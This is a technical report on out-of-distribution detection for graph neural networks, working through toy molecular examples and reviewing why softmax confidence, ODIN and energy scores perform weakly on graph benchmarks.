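# Out-of-distribution detection for graph neural networks: why standard scoring functions struggle on graph data

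## Graph neural networks and the task of flagging unfamiliar inputs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, where a graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and online shops can use them to look for fraud among accounts, devices and payments. A GNN produces an output for any graph in the right format, including graphs unlike everything in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging those graphs. Inputs from the same population as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Many detectors compute a score from an already trained network, and the best-known scores were developed for image classifiers. On graphs, these scores perform inconsistently and are often no better than chance.

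Consider a GNN that predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV. Someone feeds it a molecule whose core ring structure, or scaffold, is absent from the training set. The network still outputs a probability for each answer, and often a high one. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?*, call this failure chemical hallucination. They took MiniMol, a GNN with pretraining on large chemical datasets, put a small classifier on top, and used the classifier's confidence to sort familiar molecules from unfamiliar ones. At the cutoff where 95% of the familiar molecules passed, 95.3% of the molecules with new scaffolds passed too. (Random numbers would have let through 95%.)

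High confidence is harmful because accuracy also falls on unfamiliar inputs. In *DrugOOD*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested networks that predict how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein. The predictor's AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 87.15 on familiar molecular scaffolds to 69.54 on new ones. Errors on unfamiliar structures persisted even under training methods that take uncertainty into account, according to results by Tan and colleagues (2026) cited in *MOOD*, a benchmark on materials such as oxides and carbides (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026). Many materials models do regression, meaning that they output a single number, such as a stiffness, with no probability attached. The output then gives little or no sign that the model is extrapolating.

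### From atoms to logits

Each node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. If the node is an atom, the numbers might encode its element and charge. Message passing then updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors.

Without its hydrogens, which chemists usually leave out, ethanol is a chain of three atoms, carbon–carbon–oxygen, and is small enough to work through by hand. Each carbon starts with the feature vector (1, 0) and the oxygen with (0, 1). Under a simple update rule, each atom adds its neighbours' vectors to its own.

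| Atom | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Middle carbon | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |

The two carbons start with identical vectors. After one round the vectors differ, because only the middle carbon is bonded to the oxygen. The end carbon's second number stays at zero until round two, when the oxygen's contribution reaches it through the middle carbon. After L rounds, a node's vector depends only on what lies within L edges of it.

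Real networks scale each node's contribution. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the graph convolutional network, the standard model, for its experiments. In this model, the contribution of node j to node i is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where d is the number of a node's neighbours plus one for the node itself. The middle carbon has d = 3 and the two end atoms have d = 2, so the middle carbon's new vector is 1/3 of its own plus $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, of each neighbour's. This gives (0.74, 0.41), where the simple rule gave (2, 1). The network then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a nonlinear function before the next round begins.

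To make a prediction about the whole molecule, the network has to combine the three vectors into one. This step is called pooling, and it usually takes the sum, mean or maximum over the nodes. Summing ethanol's one-round vectors gives (5, 2), which is the graph's embedding, the vector that the network computes before its final layer. Dimethyl ether has the same three atoms in a different order, carbon–oxygen–carbon. Its one-round vectors are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), which sum to (4, 3), so sum pooling distinguishes the two molecules. Maximum pooling can't distinguish them if it takes the largest value in each position, because the result is (2, 1) for both.

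The final layer turns the embedding into logits, one raw score per class. Suppose the logit for class A is the first number of the embedding minus the second, and the logit for class B is the second number. Ethanol's logits are then 3 and 2. Softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, converts them into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. To classify single nodes, the network skips the pooling and computes each node's logits from its own vector.

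MiniMol works the same way on a larger scale. It converts a molecule's text formula into a graph of atoms and bonds, and its GNN turns the graph into an embedding of 512 numbers. The classifier that He and colleagues trained on these embeddings converts them into logits.

### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector assigns each input x a score S(x) and flags x when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. This report discusses three such scores. The softmax confidence score is one minus the largest class probability (0.27 for the toy ethanol). The energy score is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits (−3.31 for the same molecule). The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the embedding to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the training data's spread.

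From here on, a larger score always means a more unfamiliar input. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the same convention in the latest version of their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, but the literature is not consistent. In *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a benchmark of 18 methods, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that a larger score means a graph is more likely to be OOD, but the formula directly below that sentence labels a graph OOD when its score is low. The slip is easy to make, but a detector coded from that formula would flag the familiar graphs.

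### Node-level and graph-level detection

In graph-level detection, the input is a whole graph, such as a molecule. A molecule can be OOD even if all its atoms are of common types, because the atoms may connect in an unfamiliar way.

In node-level detection, the input is one node in a larger graph, such as a transaction in a payment network. ID and OOD nodes can be direct neighbours, and message passing mixes their vectors before the detector computes a score. The decision about one node therefore depends on other nodes, as Wu and colleagues point out, whereas image detectors usually treat each picture as an independent sample. The training graph may even contain the features and edges, but not the labels, of the nodes the detector will later score.

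### What counts as unfamiliar

Whether an input is OOD depends on what the user wants to catch. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that belongs to a known class but comes from a new source. A good detector of unknown classes would accept this graph as ID, but a good detector of anything from outside the reference source would flag it as OOD, so no score can satisfy both users.

Wu and colleagues used both targets in one set of experiments. In Cora, a citation network whose nodes are papers, they withheld some topics from training and counted papers on those topics as OOD. In a social network of Twitch users, they trained on one region and counted users from other regions as OOD, although the label (whether a user streams mature content) has the same two possible values in every region.

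Molecular benchmarks mostly resemble the Twitch case. A molecule with a new scaffold still either inhibits HIV or does not, so it belongs to a known class, and a confident prediction about it may well be correct. This is a problem for any detector that relies on a classifier. When the scaffold is irrelevant to the label, a good classifier should ignore it, and the better it does this, the less trace of the new scaffold is left for a score to detect. Cai and colleagues make the more general point that an invariance that helps classification can suppress the change that the detector needs.

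Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) built the 51 data splits in *GOOD* to test how well graph models generalise, and detection researchers have since reused some of them. The benchmark separates covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (2024) describes pure concept shift as leaving the input distribution unchanged, and its detection experiments use only covariate shift. This restriction is necessary because, if the inputs have the same distribution before and after the shift, so does every score that depends on the input alone, and no detector using such a score can beat chance.

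### Size, scaffold and assay shift

Three kinds of shift recur in the molecular experiments.

Size shift means that the test molecules have a different number of atoms from the training molecules. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a split of the HIV data in which the training molecules have 17 to 222 atoms and the test molecules have 2 to 14, so a small molecule such as ethanol would be OOD.

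Scaffold shift occurs when a molecule's core structure differs from those in the training data. The core is usually defined as the Bemis–Murcko scaffold, which consists of the molecule's rings and the atoms that link them, without the side chains. Aspirin and ibuprofen share a scaffold, a single benzene ring. Caffeine has two fused rings, so it is a scaffold-shifted input for a network trained only on molecules with the benzene scaffold. Scaffold shift is common in drug discovery because researchers looking for new drugs are partly looking for new scaffolds.

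Assay shift means the labels come from a different laboratory test, often on a different target protein. Ji and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where drug designers suddenly faced a target that existing predictors had no data on. In their experiments, the predictor's AUC fell from 89.62 on familiar assays to 71.98 on new ones, about as much as it fell for new scaffolds.

Assay shift is an odd target for a detector, though, because two laboratories can test the same molecule against different proteins and get opposite results. If the network's only input is the molecule, it computes the same score both times, so the detector can only detect assay shift through differences in which molecules each laboratory chose to test.

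### AUROC, FPR95 and base rates

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

Say three ID molecules score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD molecules score 0.3 and 0.5. That makes six pairs. The OOD molecule scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. No threshold enters the calculation. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so that the unfamiliar inputs tend to look more familiar than the familiar ones. (The AUC figures from *DrugOOD* above are the same kind of quantity, but they rate the property predictor's ranking of active over inactive molecules. They do not rate a detector.)

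Reversed rankings do occur. For the MiniMol classifier on new HIV scaffolds, He and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.408 for softmax confidence. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports 0.445 for a model's uncertainty estimate on BACE, a set of candidate inhibitors of one enzyme, and a more ordinary 0.603 on molecules for another protein, CDK2. The paper's explanation for BACE is that the familiar molecules include series of close relatives with very different potencies, which leaves the model uncertain about many of them, while the new scaffolds form more uniform families. This is plausible, but the training molecules came from a random split of the data and the OOD molecules from a separate scaffold split. Unless the two were checked for overlap, some of the OOD molecules may have been in the training set,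 which could also explain the model's low uncertainty about them.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, depends on a threshold, which papers set in two ways. He and colleagues and Wu and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Lower is better, and a detector that scores inputs at random gets about 0.95. Wang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, which implies a threshold at which the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs it flags by mistake.

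The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose half of the OOD inputs score far above everything else and the other half score exactly like ID inputs. If the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also accepts 95% of the indistinguishable half and none of the rest, so FPR95 is 0.475. Under the other definition, the detector must catch 95% of all OOD inputs. This requires flagging 90% of the indistinguishable half, and therefore 90% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is 0.90. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

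AUROC and FPR95 also don't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, which can matter more in practice than either number. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. A detector catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which is 495. Of its 555 flags, 60 are correct, or about 11%.

That detector, with an FPR95 of 0.40, is a decent one. The lowest FPR95 that He and colleagues measured for softmax confidence on any of their twelve MiniMol splits was 0.698. At that rate, about 30 of 525 flags on the same 10,000 inputs would be correct, or fewer than 6%. Whether 11% is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check a flag, though it is still roughly eleven times the hit rate of checking inputs at random. Checking the flags could be well worthwhile if each check takes one quick simulation, but probably not if it takes a week in the laboratory.

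Benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they use balanced test sets. Yu and colleagues cut their ID and OOD sets to equal size, and the molecular-shift datasets of Wang and colleagues have 500 test graphs of each kind. With 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD inputs, the detector from the example would flag 3,250 inputs, about 92% of them correctly, with the same AUROC and FPR95. Some papers add AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD inputs, so Cai and colleagues report it separately for each proportion in their experiments.

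### What differs from images

An image classifier usually receives pictures of one fixed size, with pixels arranged on a regular grid. Graphs in a single dataset can range from a handful of atoms to hundreds, and pooling must map them all to embeddings of the same length. A node can have any number of neighbours in no particular order, so message passing and pooling must give the same result however the nodes are numbered. Graph structure is also discrete. A bond is either present or absent, so a molecule's structure can't change gradually the way a picture's brightness can, and moving one oxygen atom turns ethanol into dimethyl ether. In node-level detection, the inputs are connected to one another, so they are not independent samples.

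Scores from image research have done poorly in broad tests on graphs, though none of this proves that they must fail there. Yu and colleagues ran fifteen detectors, most of them familiar from image research, on 264 combinations of material property, network and shift. The best had a mean AUROC of 0.531, close to chance. Cai and colleagues likewise found eight methods near chance on synthetic graphs when only the node features or only the connections between nodes changed. The detectors in the materials study used distances, densities and similar measures on embeddings. They did not include softmax confidence or energy, which need class logits that a regression network does not produce.

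## Softmax confidence on graphs

Softmax confidence needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. For a network with K classes and logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the probability of class k and the OOD score are

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

where MSP stands for maximum softmax probability. Take the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32, so the confidence is 54.60/58.32 = 0.936 and the OOD score is 0.064.

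Predictive entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is a similar score that uses all the class probabilities. Here it is 0.27, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. With two classes, entropy and softmax confidence always rank inputs in the same order. With more classes the rankings can differ, but usually not by much, so evidence about one score mostly applies to the other.

### Why it was a reasonable baseline on images

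Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the softmax confidence score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and tested it on images, text and speech. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score separated test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. With a classifier of handwritten digits, it separated digits from typeset letters with an AUROC of 0.85.

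A digit classifier gave random noise an average softmax confidence of 91%. Real digits usually got even higher confidence, so the AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 0.90. A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, so badly inflated probabilities can still make a usable score. The ranking got worse as the unfamiliar inputs came closer to the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 0.61.

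The score has held up better than most methods from 2016. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe it as still highly competitive on image benchmarks, although they think the whole approach is a mistake. On harder tests, even competitive scores perform poorly. Across 14 image models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they found an average FPR95 above 60% for softmax confidence and similar scores.

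### What ODIN adds

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced, keeps the trained network and makes two changes to the score. One is to divide every logit by a temperature T, often as high as 1,000, before the softmax. This flattens the probabilities, and it can also reorder the inputs:

| Logits | Gaps below the top logit | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
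|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 3 and 4 | 0.936 | 0.415 |
| (6, 3.5, 0) | 2.5 and 6 | 0.922 | 0.430 |

At T = 1, the softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, so the input in the top row looks more familiar. At a high temperature, the score depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, so the input in the bottom row looks more familiar. Liang and colleagues argue that this suits images. A photograph of a dog has a logit for "cat" close to the one for "dog" but a much lower one for "truck", like the bottom row, whereas an unfamiliar image may have one large logit and several smaller ones of similar size.

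With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing the logits by the temperature T shrinks this gap by the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. Many molecular tasks have exactly two classes, such as active and inactive, so ODIN's temperature scaling has no effect on their AUROC.

The other change is a small step in the input, in whichever direction raises the confidence:

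$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

Here S(x;T) is the confidence at temperature T, and the gradient gives how fast its logarithm changes with each pixel. For a small enough ε, the step raises the log-confidence by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the step raises their confidence more than that of unfamiliar images and makes the two easier to separate by score.

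ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with crops from another photograph collection. It helped far less when the OOD images resembled the training data. With 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes held out as OOD, FPR95 fell by only two to four percentage points on each of three networks and stayed near 80%. Most graph benchmarks that withhold a class are closer to the second test.

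ODIN also needs tuning. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, though they report that the choice of tuning dataset doesn't seem to matter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε without OOD images, which helps when the user doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Why the small step does not suit atoms and bonds

The largest ε that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004. An image is still valid after its pixels change by that much. In the ethanol example, where carbon has the feature vector (1, 0) and oxygen (0, 1), a step of that size might turn a carbon into (0.996, 0.004), which doesn't represent any atom. The formula can still be evaluated there, but the network was trained only on whole atoms. Its slope between carbon and oxygen is therefore a by-product of the fit, and there is little reason to expect that slope to be steeper for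 familiar molecules.

Rounding back to a real atom undoes the step. Switching fully to oxygen requires a change of 1, 250 times the largest ε above, so the small-step approximation no longer holds. It also produces a different molecule, whose correct label may differ. Bonds are harder to perturb, because typical GNN software takes them as a list of connected pairs, which has no gradient unless someone adds an adjustable weight to each pair.

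The step makes more sense when the node features are continuous, as with numerical summaries of a paper's text in a citation network. Even then, changing one node's features also changes its neighbours' vectors through message passing. Researchers still run ODIN on graphs as a baseline. *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026), for example, replaces the image network with a graph convolutional network. On molecules, ODIN performs about the same as plain softmax confidence. In experiments by He and colleagues, the two methods' AUROCs are within 0.02 of each other on ten of the twelve MiniMol splits.

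Some graph methods adjust the input without the pixel-style step. *GOODAT* (2024) learns a mask over the test graph while keeping the GNN fixed. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) generates two altered versions of each graph, one to capture class-specific patterns and one to capture patterns common to all the training data.

### High confidence from comparing known classes

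Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, with no share for "none of these". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same top probability, 0.936, as logits of 4, 1 and 0, even though every class has a low raw score. An out-of-distribution graph therefore gets high confidence whenever it resembles one known class much more than the others, even if it resembles none of them closely.

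The toy network from the ethanol example shows how this can reverse a ranking. As before, logit A is the embedding's first number minus its second, and logit B is its second number. Suppose all the training molecules contain oxygen, so propane, a chain of three carbons, is OOD.

| Molecule | Embedding | Logits (A, B) | Confidence | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol (ID) | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
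| Dimethyl ether (ID) | (4, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Propane (OOD) | (7, 0) | (7, 0) | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Propane has the same number of atoms as the other two, so this is not an effect of size. The network distinguishes A from B partly by the strength of the oxygen-related signal, and propane has none, which makes it an extreme case of class A. Its embedding lies outside the range of the other two in both coordinates, so the network does contain the information that propane is unusual, but the softmax score discards it.

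### ReLU networks far from the data

The model's confidence about propane is part of a more general pattern. Many networks, including GNNs, use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a classifier assigns a probability close to 1 to one class if the input moves far enough in almost any direction.

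The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region each logit is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. Unless two classes have identical slopes, which is very unlikely in a trained network, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows in proportion to α.
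4. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1.

With the constants left out, doubling the logits (4, 1, 0) raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997, and tripling them raises it to 0.9999. Any fixed temperature only delays this, since a large enough α still brings the confidence close to 1. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN's input step moves the input toward higher confidence anyway. They also show that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. The response of these networks fades with distance from the training points, so they return nearly equal probabilities for all classes when the input is far away.

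The theorem assumes an unbounded input space. Hein and colleagues note that it therefore does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, and for the same reason it does not apply directly to atom features that are always 0 or 1. An embedding can be unbounded, however, and under sum pooling a graph's embedding can keep growing as the graph gains nodes. If the layers after pooling are an ordinary ReLU network, the same argument applies to them with the embedding as input. The argument does not establish how far out an input must be for the problem to occur. The unfamiliar inputs in a benchmark may be nowhere near that far out, so how often the problem occurs has to be measured.

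### Five uncertainty methods on held-out classes

Bazhenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison of such scores on whole graphs in *Towards OOD Detection in Graph Classification from Uncertainty Estimation Perspective*. They removed one class from a dataset, trained a classifier on the remaining classes, and measured how well its uncertainty ranked the removed graphs above validation graphs from the known classes. They repeated this for every class in five datasets, which gave 35 detection problems, and averaged the results for each problem over five random splits.

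| Dataset | Classes | Graphs | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 6 enzyme types | 600 | 33 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 3 film genres | 1,500 | 13 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 5 discussion forums | 4,999 | 509 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 11 discussion forums | 11,929 | 391 |
| TRIANGLES | 10 (number of triangles, 1 to 10) | 45,000 | 21 |

Only the ENZYMES graphs have natural node features. In the other four datasets, every node has the same constant feature, so all the information is in the connections, and ODIN's input perturbation step would have had nothing meaningful to adjust.

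The simplest of the five methods uses the predictive entropy of a single GNN. Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions from repeated runs of one GNN with random parts switched off, and a deep ensemble averages the predictions of several independently trained GNNs. The other two methods estimate how densely the training data fill the region around a graph's embedding. NUQ uses a kernel density estimate, which adds up a small bump around each training point, and NatPostNet uses a normalising flow, a network that learns a probability density.

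With several predictions, uncertainty can be split into two parts. *Data uncertainty* is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and *knowledge uncertainty* is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the data uncertainty. If two networks both predict (0.5, 0.5), the data uncertainty is 0.69 and the knowledge uncertainty is zero. If one predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but 0.37 of the 0.69 is knowledge uncertainty because the networks disagree. Bazhenov and colleagues found that knowledge uncertainty was generally the better OOD score. This makes sense because even a familiar graph can be ambiguous between two classes.

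The entropy-based methods failed most clearly on the triangle-counting data. They did fairly well when the removed class was in the middle of the range, such as graphs with five triangles, but their AUROC dropped significantly as the removed class moved towards one triangle or ten. A likely reason is that a five-triangle graph falls between the known classes "four" and "six", which splits the prediction. A one-triangle graph has only "two" as a neighbouring class, so the model would predict "two" with high confidence.

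In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, though, the one-triangle graphs looked easier to separate from the rest than the five-triangle graphs did. This matches the earlier propane example, but with real data. The plots use t-SNE, which distorts distances, so they are only suggestive. Bazhenov and colleagues conclude that entropy alone is not enough and that a detector may also need the geometry of the embeddings.

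On the larger Reddit dataset, Bazhenov and colleagues found that whichever forum they removed, NatPostNet often assigned its threads to WorldNews, which they call a default class. An operator would therefore have more reason to doubt a prediction of WorldNews than any other, but scores based only on the size of the top probability don't account for which class was predicted. Forums whose embeddings lay far from the others, such as TrollXChromosomes, tended to be easier to detect.

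No method did best in every test. The ensemble and both density methods did much better on IMDB-MULTI than on ENZYMES, and Bazhenov and colleagues suggest that chemistry may need specially designed networks, but one dataset of each kind is weak evidence for this. ENZYMES also has only about 100 graphs per class, compared with 500 for IMDB-MULTI, which could explain the gap instead.

Ensembles have since become the de facto reference for new uncertainty methods, according to *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which also describes their results as consistently strong across tasks. Training an ensemble takes several times as much compute as training a single model, and ensembles still measure uncertainty about which known class is correct.

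### Doubt about the label

Li and colleagues think this last point is fatal to softmax confidence. A score computed from class probabilities measures how unsure the model is about which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from the training population. The model can be unsure how to label an input from that population, or confident about one from outside it.

In-distribution inputs can have ambiguous labels. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model should be uncertain. Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of unknown classes and found an AUROC of around 0.6. The BACE molecules in the previous section may be a similar case.

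Models can also label unfamiliar inputs confidently. The ImageNet models had the same range of uncertainty on images of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was no better than chance. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 0.95 on another dataset, SNLI.

Li and colleagues think their argument also applies to ensembles. More training data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, so knowledge uncertainty shrinks, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a model that got worse at detecting such inputs as its training set grew. But they trained only a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough data can fully determine such a layer's parameters. Members of a deep ensemble can agree on all the training data and still disagree elsewhere, so the argument is weaker for deep ensembles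 than Li and colleagues suggest.

They argue similarly against using distances between embeddings. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same embeddings as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537. Logits are computed from the embedding, so if two inputs have the same embedding, softmax confidence can't tell them apart either. All their experiments use images or text, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the type of data, and the propane example has the same structure.

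The argument shows that softmax confidence comes with no guarantee, but the score can still be useful because doubt about the label and unfamiliarity often go together, as in the early image results. Users also sometimes want to know how doubtful the label is. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors as a separate problem from the start, and softmax confidence separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.93. He et al. likewise distinguish OOD detection from selective prediction, in which a model limits its error rate by declining to answer when its confidence is low. For nodes, Cai et al. describe GKDE, a method that computes vacuity (a lack of evidence) to find OOD nodes and dissonance (conflicting evidence) to find likely misclassifications.

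Suppose a network is right about 90 of 100 familiar molecules and 70 of 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the unfamiliar molecules. This throws away 70 correct predictions and keeps 10 wrong ones. A perfect error detector rejects the 40 wrong predictions and keeps the 160 right ones, which a chemist choosing what to synthesise would surely prefer. Yet an OOD benchmark would give it a poor mark. If the detector scores every error 1 and every correct answer 0, its AUROC for telling unfamiliar from familiar molecules is

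$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_{\text{OOD}} - e_{\text{ID}})$$

where e is the network's error rate on each group. Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.60. Some of the weak AUROCs in the literature may therefore belong to scores that are doing a useful job, just not the one under test. Li and colleagues accept part of this. They write that many applications would do better with a model that copes with a mild shift than with one that merely flags it.

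This reply applies only to inputs whose correct class is among the known classes. If the class is new, every prediction is wrong, so $e_{\text{OOD}}$ is 1 and the same perfect error detector would reach an AUROC of 0.95. On the triangle graphs, confidence fails at detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Reversed rankings are also hard to explain this way, because by the formula a perfect error detector falls below 0.5 only if the network has a lower error rate on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The MiniMol classifier's ranking was reversed on new HIV scaffolds, so either the network is more accurate on those scaffolds or its confidence is a misleading guide to its errors as well.

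## Energy scores and the part of the logits that training leaves free

The energy score keeps the raw level of the logits, which softmax discards. For a network with logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$, it is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The logits 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07. The logits −6, −9 and −10 give the same softmax confidence, 0.936, but have an energy of 5.93, so the energy score ranks the input that produced them as less familiar.

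The two scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the largest class probability gives

$$\ln \max_k p_k(x) = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

In the first example, the top logit plus the energy is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, which is the logarithm of the softmax confidence, 0.936. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to explain why softmax confidence might be the weaker detector. Familiar inputs tend to have a larger top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of its examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

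Liu and colleagues also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) had already shown how to define a density from any classifier as $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Low energy then means high density by definition. But the same definition applies to an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the density resembles that of the training data.

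### Results on images and on graphs

With a CIFAR-10 classifier and six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, textures and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. *TriScore* (2026) still describes energy as stronger than softmax confidence in many large-scale image settings. It also notes that some classes get larger logits than others whatever the input, so it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

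The gains on graphs have been smaller. In each of nine tests that Wu and colleagues ran on a citation network, a network of products bought together and a network of co-authors, the AUROCs of energy and softmax confidence were within 0.01 of each other. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) also compared the two scores in *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs*. On four homophilic datasets, where connected nodes tend to share a class, the average AUROC was 0.83 for softmax confidence and 0.86 for energy. On three heterophilic datasets, where connected nodes tend to differ in class, both scores averaged 0.70.

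### A constant that leaves the loss unchanged

Adding a constant s to every logit doesn't change the class probabilities, but it multiplies every exponential by $e^s$ and so lowers the energy by s. Logits of (2, −2) and (5, 1) both give a confidence of 0.982, but their energies are −2.02 and −5.02. Because the constant can differ from one input to the next, two networks can assign identical class probabilities to every input and still rank the inputs in opposite orders by energy.

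Most classifiers train by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. The loss and its derivative with respect to each logit are

$$L = -f_y + \ln \sum_{k} e^{f_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1, and so do the indicator terms, so the derivatives sum to zero. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the derivatives are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. A gradient step taken directly on the logits would raise the first by as much as it lowers the other two combined, and the average logit would stay where it was. The loss gives no direct signal about this common level.

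*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows how the same symmetry constrains the network's weights. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, plus a bias. For each entry, the gradients of its K weights sum to zero, so in the limit of very small training steps the sum of those weights stays at its starting value. The common level of the logits, measured by their average, is therefore a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, with coefficients fixed by the random initialisation.

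Training changes the embedding only in response to the differences between the classes' weights. The average logit may still help a detector, for example if unfamiliar graphs happen to have small embeddings, but any such benefit would be a by-product of training.

In practice, weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and nothing in the loss opposes its effect on the sums, so the average logit slowly approaches the same constant for every input. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, can also move the sums when there are three or more classes. With two classes, the gradients are exact opposites, so Adam's steps cancel too.

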